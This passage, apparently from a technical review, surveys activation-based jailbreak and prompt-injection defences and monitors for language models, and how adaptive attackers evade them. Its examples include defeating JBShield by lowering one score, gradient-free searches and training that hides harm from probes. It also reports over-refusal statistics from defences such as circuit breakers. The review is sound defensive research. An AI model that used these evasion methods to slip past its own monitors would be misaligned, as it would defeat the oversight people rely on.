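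The method was less successful against prompt injection, for which each pair contained the same task with and without a malicious instruction in the data. With activation consistency, fixed attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded less than 3% of the time on all three benchmarks. On GPT-OSS-20B, output consistency was better on all three, with fixed attacks succeeding 4.4% to 27.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% to 39.3% for activation consistency. The ranking reversed under a trained attacker, which succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 37.0% of examples with activation consistency and 57.4% with output consistency. On Gemma 4, the trained attacker succeeded on at least 96% of examples with either method.

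To cover the attack that Yona and colleagues described, the training data would need pairs in which earlier text changes a word's meaning. The loss would work the same way, but Shah and colleagues trained only on reworded requests and injected instructions, so it is unknown whether the effect would extend to this attack.

### Rewarding safe reasoning

A reasoning model can write harmful material in its chain of thought and then refuse in its final answer. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CRAFT, a method meant to correct the reasoning as well as the answer. It rewards a model partly for its hidden states.

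CRAFT takes the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning, and a small network converts it into a vector z. From labelled examples, the method learns a centre μ for each of three kinds of reasoning: safe, unsafe and "rethink", which covers unclear cases that need reconsidering. It then uses reinforcement learning to increase a weighted sum of three rewards:

R_latent = α·cos(z, μ_safe) − β·cos(z, μ_unsafe) + γ·cos(z, μ_rethink)

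R_text = 2P − 1

R_consistency = 1 − |p − P|

Here P is the probability that a separate model, which reads the final answer, assigns to that answer being safe, and p is the probability of safety that CRAFT computes from z. Suppose the model refuses, so that P is 0.95, but its hidden state looks unsafe, with p at 0.25. The text reward is then 0.9, close to its maximum, but the consistency reward is only 0.3. If the hidden state also looked safe, with p at 0.9, the consistency reward would rise to 0.95.

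CRAFT reduced the harmfulness score for Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning on one benchmark from 0.687 to 0.165, and the score for its final answers from 0.370 to 0.056. Averaged over both measures and two benchmarks, the score fell from 0.524 to 0.099, compared with 0.130 for the best alternative method. When the stage that organises the hidden states was removed, leaving only the text reward, the average was 0.423. The hidden-state rewards therefore seem to account for most of the improvement. Average accuracy in mathematics and coding rose from 0.569 to 0.602, which Luo and colleagues attribute to training on good examples of reasoning.

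### Steering only when the state looks wrong

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, but adding the same vector to every prompt's hidden states can harm ordinary answers. Lampinen and colleagues found that the vector's effect can also reverse during a conversation. Guan and colleagues found that DPO worked far better when data were plentiful. Two newer methods therefore make the change to the hidden states depend on the prompt.

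Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroArmor*, compare each prompt with three safe variants on the same topic, such as a request to analyse the risks or to suggest a lawful alternative. They run the model on all four and measure how far each last-token state h lies along a fixed safety direction v:

c = h·v / |v|²

If the variants score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the prompt scores −0.3, the prompt differs from their average by 0.5. NeuroArmor combines this gap with two other measures of inconsistency, as well as keyword rules and signs of escalation over several turns. If the result is suspicious, NeuroArmor either pushes the hidden state toward refusal or guides the model to a harmless interpretation of the request.

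Giving each prompt its own variants partly addresses a weakness of monitors that compare every prompt with the same reference. But the safety direction stays fixed, and the system builds the variants from the prompt's text or from stored summaries. If a prompt uses an innocent word to stand for something harmful, the variants might be about the innocent topic. The mismatch between the variants and the prompt's intended meaning could then reveal the hidden meaning or make the comparison meaningless.

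| Result on Llama 3 8B in tests by Lin and colleagues | Malicious prompts not blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.56% | 30.26% |
| Fixed steering vector | 23.92% | 33.54% |
| Llama Guard 3 (reads text) | 26.61% | 9.61% |
| NeuroArmor | 1.57% | 22.05% |
| NeuroArmor without safe variants | 30.32% | 34.33% |

Some unblocked answers are harmless, so Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the content. By that measure, NeuroArmor reduced the share of malicious prompts that got harmful answers from 25.66% to 0.87%. Attacks spread over several turns were harder to stop, and 13.83% got through. The strongest attack the researchers designed against the detector got through 15.6% of the time. NeuroArmor increased running time by about 20%.

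Steering methods that learn from known attacks often fail against others. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an earlier method on one family of attacks against Mistral 7B. The model's harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 100, was 8.8 under that family but averaged 32.3 under five others. Their own method simulates the hidden states that a jailbreak might produce instead of using jailbreak prompts.

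The simulation starts from the states of plain harmful requests that the model refuses. It searches for directions that cause large, consistent changes in later layers when added to those states, and favours results that the current steering finds hard to correct. A small neural network then learns to correct them. It assigns every hidden state a number f(h), which training makes higher for refusals than for other states. At run time, the system repeatedly moves the state in the direction in which f rises fastest:

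h ← h + η∇f(h)

Training makes f steep around the simulated jailbreaks and nearly flat around harmless states. With a step size η of 0.5, four steps would move a state by about 2 where the slope is 1, but only by about 0.02 where the slope is 0.01. The same network can therefore correct a suspicious state strongly while barely changing a harmless one.

The method resembles latent adversarial training in that it alternates between finding bad states and correcting them, but it doesn't change the language model's weights. The defence became weaker when Chen and colleagues searched only for states that make the model begin its reply with a fixed compliant phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that targeted searches worked better than untargeted ones, but their untargeted search looked only for damaging states, whereas Chen and colleagues also look for varied ones.

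An attacker who optimised prompts against the steered Mistral model raised its harmfulness score from 7.10 to 12.55, or to 15.54 with access to the steering network. The unprotected model scored 63.34.

### Refusals and lost ability

Chen and colleagues also compared several defences on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions close to the boundary of what a model should refuse. Each cell in the table gives the average harmfulness score under six known attacks, followed by the share of OR-Bench questions the model refused.

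| Defence tested by Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 / 7.4% | 59.7 / 1.7% | 33.3 / 4.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9 / 49.0% | 5.4 / 83.3% | 5.7 / 35.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.1 / 38.4% | 6.7 / 32.3% | 5.8 / 28.3% |
| Simulated-activation steering | 4.0 / 16.6% | 5.3 / 20.7% | 4.5 / 23.3% |

All three defences give similar protection, but circuit breakers make Mistral refuse most of the harmless questions. The comparison somewhat favours the steering method, because Chen and colleagues developed it and trained it on other OR-Bench questions. Even so, the steering method made Mistral refuse about twelve times as many harmless questions as before.

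These drawbacks barely showed in the original tests. Zou and colleagues reported nearly unchanged conversation scores, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Ordinary requests rarely come close to the boundary, so they are a weak test of over-refusal. NeuroArmor, for example, blocked 0.37% of prompts in one harmless set but 47.76% in OR-Bench's hardest set, though the original model had blocked 65.35% of the hardest set.

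Over-refusal is harder to correct in a trained model than in a monitor, because a refusal built into the weights has no threshold to raise or separate alarm to overrule. Run-time steering is easier to adjust. When Lin and colleagues intervened slightly before the last layer, NeuroArmor blocked only 6.0% of harmless prompts but let through 10.3% of malicious ones.

Models can also lose general ability. Activation consistency training against jailbreaks reduced scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for output consistency training. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell the most, from 83.1% to 75.2%. For that model, output consistency training looks like the better choice against jailbreaks, because it did at least as well against both kinds of attacker and lowered the MMLU score by only 2.4 points.

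### Training on the signal that a monitor reads

Rewarding a model when its hidden states score as safe can raise the score without making the model safer, because the score is only a proxy for safety. A monitor that uses the same score may then stop detecting harm.

Suppose a harmful plan produces the hidden state (2, 2), a harmless one produces (0, 0), and a probe reads only the first number. Training that penalises a high probe score could remove the harmful plan, or it could keep the plan and change its hidden state to (0, 2). The probe would then give both plans the same score, but later layers could still use the second number to carry out the harmful plan. A new probe could find the difference, but only if it were trained on correctly labelled examples of harmful plans.

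Luo and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, CRAFT training cannot settle on a model whose hidden states score as unsafe while its answers score as safe. One assumption is that the model can change its hidden state slightly without changing its output. Such a model could increase its reward by adjusting the state while reasoning exactly as before. The result therefore guarantees that the two scores nearly agree, but not that the hidden-state score still measures safety.

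CRAFT's results suggest that the training did more than this, because a separate model also judged the written reasoning to be safer. The reinforcement learning algorithm may also have helped. It scores finished responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely, which puts less direct pressure on the hidden states than adjusting the weights through the probe would. A model could still learn to phrase harmful reasoning so that its states score as safe. Luo and colleagues' main experiments do not test whether the score remains accurate after training, so the size of this risk for CRAFT is unknown.

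The other training methods could affect monitors too. Circuit breakers move harmful states from their original positions, so a probe trained on the original model may miss them. Activation consistency might help a monitor, because it moves the states for disguised requests toward those for plain ones. Doda's last-token probes caught plain requests much more reliably than disguised ones, so they might work better on a model trained this way. However, the attacks that still succeed may be those whose states did not move, and a probe would probably miss these too.

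Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to check the trained model. This monitor should read different layers and learn from different labels than the probes used in training, because training that hides harm from one probe could also hide it from a similar one. Developers would also need to compare the monitor's scores with the model's behaviour, since two probes that have failed in the same way would still agree.

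## Do these defences hold when attackers adapt to them?

A defender chooses a detector that gives each input x a score s(x), and blocks the input if its score is above a threshold τ. The attacker moves second and needs only one input that gets harmful help from the model without triggering the alarm. If H is the set of inputs that would get such help, an attack exists whenever

min over x in H of s(x) ≤ τ

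A static test measures the share of a fixed sample from H that scores above τ, but an attacker needs only one input from H that does not. A monitor that catches 99.9% of past attacks and one that catches 90% both fail if the attacker can find such an input. The search might take longer against one monitor than the other, but past attacks are poor evidence of this because the people who wrote them were usually not trying to lower the monitor's score.

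*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) shows that hidden-state monitors can score almost perfectly on familiar prompts but do poorly on reworded ones. On prompts like those in their training data, the paper's monitors all had an AUROC of at least 0.998. The researchers then reworded requests so that harmful ones looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. Latent Guard, a published hidden-state monitor, scored only 0.54 to 0.71 on these, depending on the model, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.75. Using 20 times as much training data raised Latent Guard's score only from 0.63 to 0.65. The researchers did not tailor the rewording to lower any monitor's score, so an attacker who did might lower it further.

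Attackers who target the defence itself usually succeed. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two large re-tests. In one, Zhan and colleagues got past all eight published defences against prompt injection more than half the time. In the other, Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve published defences. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found a wide range of methods for monitoring hidden states consistently vulnerable, although probes that read several layers or the model's reply held up better. Many newer papers leave the question open. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), for example, lists adaptive attacks on hidden states as future work.

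### What the attacker can see and change

How hard the search is depends on the attacker's access.

| What the attacker has | What they can do | What can still stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Text access to a hosted model | Try prompts and watch for refusals or blocks | Any monitor, and limits on attempts |
| Knowledge of the monitor, or a copy of it | Search in private until a prompt passes | A secret that the copy lacks, or a monitor that is truly hard to evade |
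| The deployed model's weights | Run the model without the monitor | Only what training has built into the weights |

Attackers often know the monitor they are trying to evade. Many providers use text classifiers that anyone can download, so an attacker can practise on an exact copy without the provider seeing any of the failed attempts.

An attacker who has the weights can run the model without the monitor, so they don't need to fool it. Activation monitors therefore protect hosted models but not released ones. Defences trained into the model are harder to remove, but as described earlier, users of a released model can undo some kinds by editing hidden states.

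Researchers often give a test attacker the model's weights, so that the attacker can calculate how each change to a prompt would affect the monitor's score. The finished prompt must still get past the monitor. This tests a very well-informed attacker against a hosted service, but not someone who runs the model on their own computer.

Attackers can also learn from the monitor's decisions if they can see them. When a reply is blocked, they know that the attempt failed. A silent monitor avoids this, but it lets the harmful reply through and is useful only for later investigation.

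### A profile that has to be consistent

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) re-tested JBShield, a monitor whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for one type of attack on Llama 3 8B. JBShield raises an alarm only if a score for toxic content and a score for signs of a jailbreak both pass their thresholds, so an attacker has to lower only one of them. When Derya and Sunar aimed attacks at the monitor, up to 53.4% succeeded (47 of the 88 prompts for which their search produced a candidate attack, out of 100 tried). Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of examples left the success rate between 43.6% and 64.1%, so the problem was the design rather than the choice of calibration data.

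Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's hidden states and the refusal direction. It does this at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a profile f of 15 numbers. It then asks how unusual the profile is, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d(f) = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

where μ is the average profile and Σ is the covariance matrix. This is the square root of the distance in TrajGuard's risk score, and it takes account of how the numbers vary together.

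Suppose the profile has only two numbers, one from a middle layer and one from the last layer. Among harmless prompts, both average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation ρ is 0.8. If u and v are how many standard deviations each number is from its average, the formula becomes

d² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²)

The profiles (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1) are equally far from the average by ordinary distance. For the first, u and v are both 2, so d² is 1.6/0.36 and d is 2.1. For the second, v is −2, so d² is 14.4/0.36 and d is 6.3. The second profile has a larger d because the two layers normally agree, which makes its combination of numbers unusual, even though neither number is more unusual on its own than those in the first.

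RTV measures how far a prompt's profile is from the average harmless profile and from the average profile of plainly harmful requests, and uses the smaller distance as its score. A high score means the prompt resembles neither kind. Plainly harmful requests score low, which is acceptable only because the model should refuse them itself. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks. Derya and Sunar calibrated it on 100 prompts of each kind, though 20 of each were enough for a detection rate of at least 97%.

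RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 on 164 of the attacks that Derya and Sunar had made against JBShield. It caught all of them at a 5% false positive rate and 81% at a 1% rate. But these attacks weren't designed to evade RTV, and Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying them. Across nine known types of jailbreak, its detection rate ranged from 58% to 100%. It did worst on fluent prompts written by another language model. These prompts have profiles much like those of harmless ones.

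They then tested an attacker who knew RTV's formula, calibration data and threshold. The attacker succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 14%. The search was also limited to 600 steps per prompt, and most searches reached that limit or came close.

### Does evading the monitor spoil the attack?

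Derya and Sunar attribute this result to a conflict between the attacker's goals. The attacker has to suppress refusal to get an answer and imitate a harmless profile to escape detection, and they argue that these goals pull the hidden states in opposite directions. If this conflict is real, it would be the best protection available, because it would remain even if the attacker knew everything about the monitor.

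Their own measurements make the conflict doubtful. Harmless prompts mostly had positive similarities to the chosen direction, while plainly harmful prompts, which the model normally refuses, had negative ones. Getting the model to comply instead of refuse should therefore bring its similarity profile closer to that of harmless prompts. The model can have that profile and still answer, as it does with harmless prompts.

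The printed formulas for the attack also contradict its description. As written, one term would push the profile away from the harmless average instead of towards it. This may be a misprint. If the code had the same error, that term weakened the attack and 7% is too low. The result also comes from only one model, and Derya and Sunar did not test attackers who can directly change the model's input vectors, leaving that to future work. The 7% is best treated as provisional until somebody repeats the test.

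A conflict seems more likely in the model's reply, which has to contain useful harmful information for the attack to succeed. As described above, the disguises that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers did make Claude's answers worse, but the amount varied too much for this to be a reliable defence.

### Ranking neighbours instead of measuring distances

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a monitor that compares each new prompt with a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 by how close their last-token hidden states are to the new prompt's, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts.

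Suppose we average the ranks of the three nearest harmless reference prompts instead of ten. If the nearest reference prompts at one layer are, in order, harmless, harmless, malicious and harmless, the harmless ones have ranks 1, 2 and 4, and the average is 2.3. If the order at another layer is malicious, malicious, harmless, malicious, harmless and harmless, the ranks are 3, 5 and 6, and the average is 4.7.

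A harmless prompt usually has low averages in all layers. A jailbreak tends to have malicious neighbours in some layers and move toward harmless ones in later layers, as the wording that gets past refusal takes effect. MTK passes the list of averages to an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and treats points that are easy to separate from the rest as unusual. The forest is trained only on harmless prompts.

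Zhang and colleagues tested MTK and four earlier detectors against attackers with full access to the model and the detector. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary instructions.

| Attacks that got a harmful answer and escaped detection, in tests by Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect (similarity to a refusal vector) | 78% | 90% |
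| SaP (a safe region at one layer) | 62% | 92% |
| HSF (a classifier on the last layer) | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe (compares gradients) | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 17% | 13% |

This is a large difference, but MTK was harder to attack for a reason that future attackers may get around. A rank changes only when one reference prompt overtakes another, so it gives a search no smooth gradient to follow. The attackers had to pursue three substitute goals instead, such as being close to harmless prompts on average. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, warns that a defence can look robust only because the attack cannot optimise through it. Zhang and colleagues did not test a search that tries many prompts and compares their scores, which doesn't need a gradient.

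One result does look like a real conflict between evading detection and getting a harmful answer. When one attack was weighted most heavily towards evasion, MTK's detection rate fell to 29%, but the attack got a harmful answer only 21% of the time. Across all 27 attack settings on Llama 2, at most 19% of attempts got a harmful answer undetected. The pattern was less regular for the other attacks, so the failures could also be due to a poor search.

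In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that MTK's 5% false positive rate did not hold on more realistic prompts. They set its threshold on 200 prompts from the same collection of ordinary instructions, and it then flagged 12% to 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. To keep to 5%, an operator would have to raise the threshold, which would let more attacks through. The researchers also found that changing a detector's reference prompts to catch more of one family of attacks could make it miss more of another. They did not test adaptive attacks, so MTK's resistance to them at a realistic threshold is unknown.

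### Keeping the direction secret

Anyone with a similar model and some labelled examples can train a close copy of an ordinary probe. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a direction that nobody could find in the original model. A secret key generates a random vector w for each monitored layer. The provider fine-tunes the model so that its hidden states point toward w when a response breaks the rules, and toward −w when it does not. A penalty keeps next-token predictions close to the original model's. The monitor measures the hidden states' cosine similarity to w over the whole response, giving later tokens more weight.

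The attacker knows everything about the method except the key. They have the original model, can use the deployed one as much as they like, and can build their own monitors with other keys. They cannot submit text to the real monitor or see its decisions.

Keeping the direction secret helps because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two of them is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in magnitude. Learning to avoid one direction should therefore teach an attacker little about avoiding another.

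| Harmful responses missed at a 1% false positive rate, in tests by Aremu and colleagues | Worst of four known attacks | Attack aimed at a stand-in for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe on the same layers | 86% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

The attacker practised on stand-ins for the defences: a smaller Qwen3Guard model for both text monitors, a separately trained probe for the ordinary probe, and a watermark with a different key for activation watermarking. Anyone can download the two text monitors, so a real attacker could practise on exact copies and might do better against them.

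Aremu and colleagues emphasise the 37%, but the same known attack escaped 68% of the time before they adapted it to the monitor. A sensible attacker would therefore use the original version. It is fairer to compare each monitor's worst result, which is 68% for watermarking and 88% to 93% for the others. Watermarking is a real improvement, but it is still a weak monitor because it misses a known attack about two thirds of the time.

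Keeping the key secret does seem to help against attackers who adapt. Practising on a separately trained ordinary probe raised the miss rate against the ordinary probe to 93%, from 75% for the unadapted attack. Practising on a watermark with the wrong key didn't help against the watermark. Prompts that escaped detection under one key also escaped it under others 24% to 59% of the time. Aremu and colleagues suspect that some responses produce a weak signal whatever the key.

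The paper makes no claim about attackers who can query the real monitor. This limits how a provider can use the method, because blocking flagged replies would reveal the monitor's decisions one at a time. The fine-tuned weights would also have to stay private, since anyone who could read the hidden states could train a probe to look for the direction. If the key leaked, the provider would need to fine-tune the model again with a new key. The fine-tuning also slightly reduces general performance, with scores on seven benchmarks changing by between +0.1 and −2.2 percentage points.

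### Why more dimensions alone do not help

A monitor that reads more numbers is not necessarily harder to fool. RTV reads only 15 numbers, while a single hidden state contains thousands, but Derya and Sunar point out that attackers have defeated detectors that read all of those thousands. Another such detector, SaP, encloses the safe hidden states at one layer within many flat boundaries and passes a state only if it is inside all of them. Under adaptive attack, its detection rate was 0% on both models. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker still has plenty of room within the boundaries because the space has so many dimensions.

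Extra dimensions can even help an attacker. Suppose a linear probe adds up d independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of +1 or −1. The score then has a standard deviation of √d. An attacker who could shift every number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score would reduce it by 0.01 × d, which is 0.01 × √d standard deviations. That is 0.04 standard deviations for 15 numbers and 0.64 for 4,096. The calculation exaggerates the power of an attacker who can only choose words, because they cannot set each number separately, but it shows why high dimension alone is no protection.

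An adaptive attack succeeds if it satisfies all the monitor's conditions and still gets a harmful answer. A second measurement helps if changing the measured value would ruin the attack, or if the attacker doesn't know what is being measured. A large activation space helps activation watermarking in the second way, by making the key harder to find.

### Combining monitors

The same test applies to combinations of monitors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that it is strictly harder to evade several detectors that work in different ways than to evade a better version of one. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers screen inputs, reasoning and outputs using text or activations, so that one safeguard can catch what another misses.

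Two monitors are harder to evade together when either alarm is enough to block a prompt than when both are needed. Suppose an activation monitor and a text monitor each miss 10% of attacks, independently, and each flag 1% of harmless prompts. If either alarm can block, only 1% of attacks get through, and at most 2% of harmless prompts are blocked. If both alarms are needed, 19% of attacks get through, and an attacker can concentrate on whichever monitor is easier to fool, which is how JBShield failed.

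A cascade has some of the same weakness, because an attack that fools the probe never reaches the text classifier. Anthropic's low escalation threshold limits the problem. To avoid escalation, an attack had to score below the top 5.5% of traffic on the probe, which is much harder than staying out of the 0.05% that the whole system flagged. Sending a random sample of the other exchanges to the text classifier would also help, because attackers could then never be sure of avoiding it.

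The independence assumption is the weak point, because an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that both monitors miss. In the watermarking experiments, 0.37⁴, or 1.9%, of attacks would escape four keys at once if failures under different keys were independent. Aremu and colleagues searched for prompts that escaped all four, and 16 of 1,000 candidates (1.6%) did. Six of those 16 also escaped a fifth key. These results are close to what independence predicts, but the monitors differed only in a secret key that the attacker could not guess.

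None of these studies compares an activation monitor with a text monitor on the same measure against an attacker who knows both. The closest evidence is the red-teaming of Anthropic's cascade, described earlier, which found only one high-risk vulnerability. The red-teamers could adapt to what they saw, but they did not have the weights or a copy of the probe.

### Limiting repeated attempts

A provider can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets by closing accounts that repeatedly set off the monitor. Suppose a monitor has a 99% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. With no limit, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the provider closes the account at the third alarm, the chance falls to 3%, because one of the first three attempts has to succeed.

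Closing accounts at the first alarm would stop even more attackers, but an innocent user who sends 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of causing at least one false alarm. The chance of causing at least three is 8%, and of at least five, 0.4%. Waiting for a fifth alarm raises the attacker's chance to only 5%. A limit can therefore spare most ordinary users and still be useful against attackers, provided that false alarms are spread randomly across users. However, someone who works on computer security or toxicology might trigger the monitor every day and soon reach the limit.

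*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a monitor of this general kind, Persist-3, which follows a stream of prompts and escalates everything after its first alarm. In an early evaluation, it stopped 67.5% of the attack prompts that had previously succeeded. It typically first intervened at the 31st prompt in a stream, which would be too late to stop an attacker who needs only one answer. The attacks were fixed, so the result does not show what happens when an attacker spreads attempts over many accounts.

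Limits also don't stop attackers from practising where the provider can't see them. They work best together with a secret, because an attacker without a good copy of the monitor has to practise on the real one. Attackers can also switch to another provider when one stops them. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that work on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field. Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

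### What an adequate test must include

*Learning to Verify* lists requirements that apply equally to language models. Researchers should attack each detector directly, check that the attack stayed within its permitted limits, and report how often it succeeded. They should also use a variety of attacks and look for signs that a search failed.

A failed search is the hardest of these to rule out. One check is to turn the monitor off and see whether the same search produces harmful answers. Another is to run the search for longer. If its success rate keeps rising, the reported figure depends as much on how long the researchers searched as on the defence. For a monitor like MTK, whose score has no gradient for an attack to follow, the tests should include at least one attack that uses only the scores.

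An attempt should count as a success only if it gets a harmful answer and escapes detection, since an attacker needs both. The main result should be the defence's worst result across all the attacks, including those that ignore the monitor, because an adapted attack can be weaker than the original, as it was in the watermarking paper. Researchers should also give the attacker the whole system that the provider would run, including its rule for combining alarms and any feedback a user would see.

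The threshold needs to be set using traffic like that of real users. Otherwise, a detector with a nominal false positive rate of 5% may catch many attacks only because it flags a quarter of all inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate for each family of attacks at a low false positive rate, because a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss almost every attack in one family.

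Human skill also makes a large difference. Timm and colleagues found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 when experts guided the choice of attacks and 63 by random search, even though the experts' set was half the size. When an automated attack fails against a monitor, the attack may therefore have been weak. Their test left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, so it is a minimum standard rather than an adaptive test.

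Finally, an attack success rate of 0% is strong evidence only if it comes from many attempts. Activation consistency training, described earlier, reduced a trained attacker's success on Qwen3-8B to 0%, but Shah and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 4%. A 4% rate would be serious for a service that receives thousands of attacks, and the interval applies only to the kind of attacker they tested.

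## What would a continuous monitor need before anyone could rely on it?

Yona and colleagues asked for defences that follow the meaning of hidden states throughout the computation. Developers can't test a monitor against that aim until they specify what it has to achieve. The table lists six requirements based on that aim, each with a test that a monitor could fail.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
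| Coverage of layers and tokens | Place the same harmful passage at different points in prompts, replies and tool results, and compare detection rates |
| Validity as the context changes | Insert examples with known labels at several points in long conversations |
| Bounded false alarms | Count the harmless conversations that cause at least one alarm |
| Early warning | Mark where the harm begins, and measure how far ahead the first alarm comes |
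| Stability under updates | Measure both error rates again, at the threshold in use, after every change to the model |
| Defined response to an alarm | Run the monitor with its response switched on, and measure the harm prevented and the harmless work interrupted |

A monitor that passed all six on ordinary traffic could still fail against the adaptive attackers described earlier.

### How many alarms would be right?

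False alarms outnumber true ones when harm is rare, as an earlier example showed, and even a much lower false positive rate may not change this. Suppose 10 in every million exchanges are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Then

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are right. Catching every harmful exchange would add only one true alarm per two million exchanges. For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000.

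These numbers limit what an operator can do when an alarm goes off. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) suggests stopping the reply, passing it to a stronger checker or asking a person to review it. At five minutes each, reviewing the alarms from a million exchanges would take 84 hours. Sending alarms to a text classifier, as in the cascades described earlier, is more practical. If the classifier confirmed 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 9 true and 10 false alarms would remain, few enough for people to review.

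### From one token to a whole conversation

As the long-prompt tests showed, a monitor that can raise an alarm at any token causes more false alarms on longer texts. If each token has an independent chance p of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the false-alarm probability p is 1 in 100,000 per token and false alarms are independent across tokens, the monitor falsely flags about 1% of 1,000-token replies. If it had a separate alarm at each of 32 layers, with the same p and independent across layers, it would falsely flag 27% of such replies. This is a reason to combine the layers into one score before applying a threshold.

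Neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states, so their false alarms tend to come together. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that, however strong this correlation is, the chance of at least one false alarm in a reply lies between p and np, where p is the false-alarm rate per token and n is the number of tokens. Here that means between 0.001% and 1%. Independence between tokens is close to the worst case. If false alarms came in runs of 50 tokens, the same number of wrongly flagged tokens would affect only about 0.02% of replies. An operator can't work out which of these figures applies from the per-token rate alone, and so has to count how many whole conversations contain a false alarm.

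Schirmer and colleagues set their threshold this way. If k of n harmless conversations raise an alarm at any point, their simpler method accepts the threshold only if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted false alarm rate. With 999 harmless conversations and a limit of 1%, at most 9 may raise an alarm. The true rate then stays within the limit on average, and a stricter version of the method keeps it there with a chosen probability. Both versions assume that the calibration conversations resemble those in use. That is easier to believe for false alarms than for missed attacks, because attackers choose their own conversations but not those of innocent users.

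A guaranteed limit on false alarms does not guarantee that a monitor will catch much harm. *CURA* (2026) describes alarms for agents that operate a computer. When the limit was 5%, the alarms interrupted 1.9% of successful runs in held-out tests and caught only 24% of failures. Raising the limit to 20% increased these figures to 14.0% and 56%.

### When is a good score a valid alarm?

Gao separates three claims that a developer might make about a probe for agents, which are models that act through tools. The weakest is that the hidden states contain usable information about some event. A stronger claim is that they predict the event better than the text available at the same moment does. The strongest is that an alarm, with its threshold fixed in advance, stays within a stated false alarm limit and still catches enough events to be useful.

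To make the strongest claim, a developer has to specify eight things:

- the event that the monitor should predict;
- the text and other information that a rival monitor could see at that moment;
- which cases count as the same, so that versions of one case don't appear in both training and test data;
- when the monitor reads the hidden states;
- the unit on which a false alarm counts, such as one request or one whole task;
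- the rival monitor used for comparison;
- how the developer sets the threshold, and on which data;
- the costs of running the monitor, reviewing alarms and interrupting work.

A monitor's false alarm rate can depend heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per task. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per attempt would flag 40% of harmless tasks that take ten independent attempts.

Gao also calculates how many harmless cases a developer needs. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases, the chance that the true false alarm rate is still above α is (1 − α)^m. When α is 5%, the developer needs 59 cases to get this chance below 5%. By the same formula, the developer needs 2,995 cases when α is 0.1% and about 300,000 when it is 1 in 100,000. The cases have to be independent, so 3,000 tokens from one conversation would not count as 3,000 cases.

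In each of the audit's four settings, Gao fixed the thresholds on separate calibration data and required the monitor to catch at least 80% of cases. The table gives results for monitors that combine hidden states with text. In the last two columns, the first figure is the false alarm rate on test data and the second is the share of cases caught.

| What the monitor had to predict in Gao's audit | AUROC | At a 5% limit | At a 10% limit |
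|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
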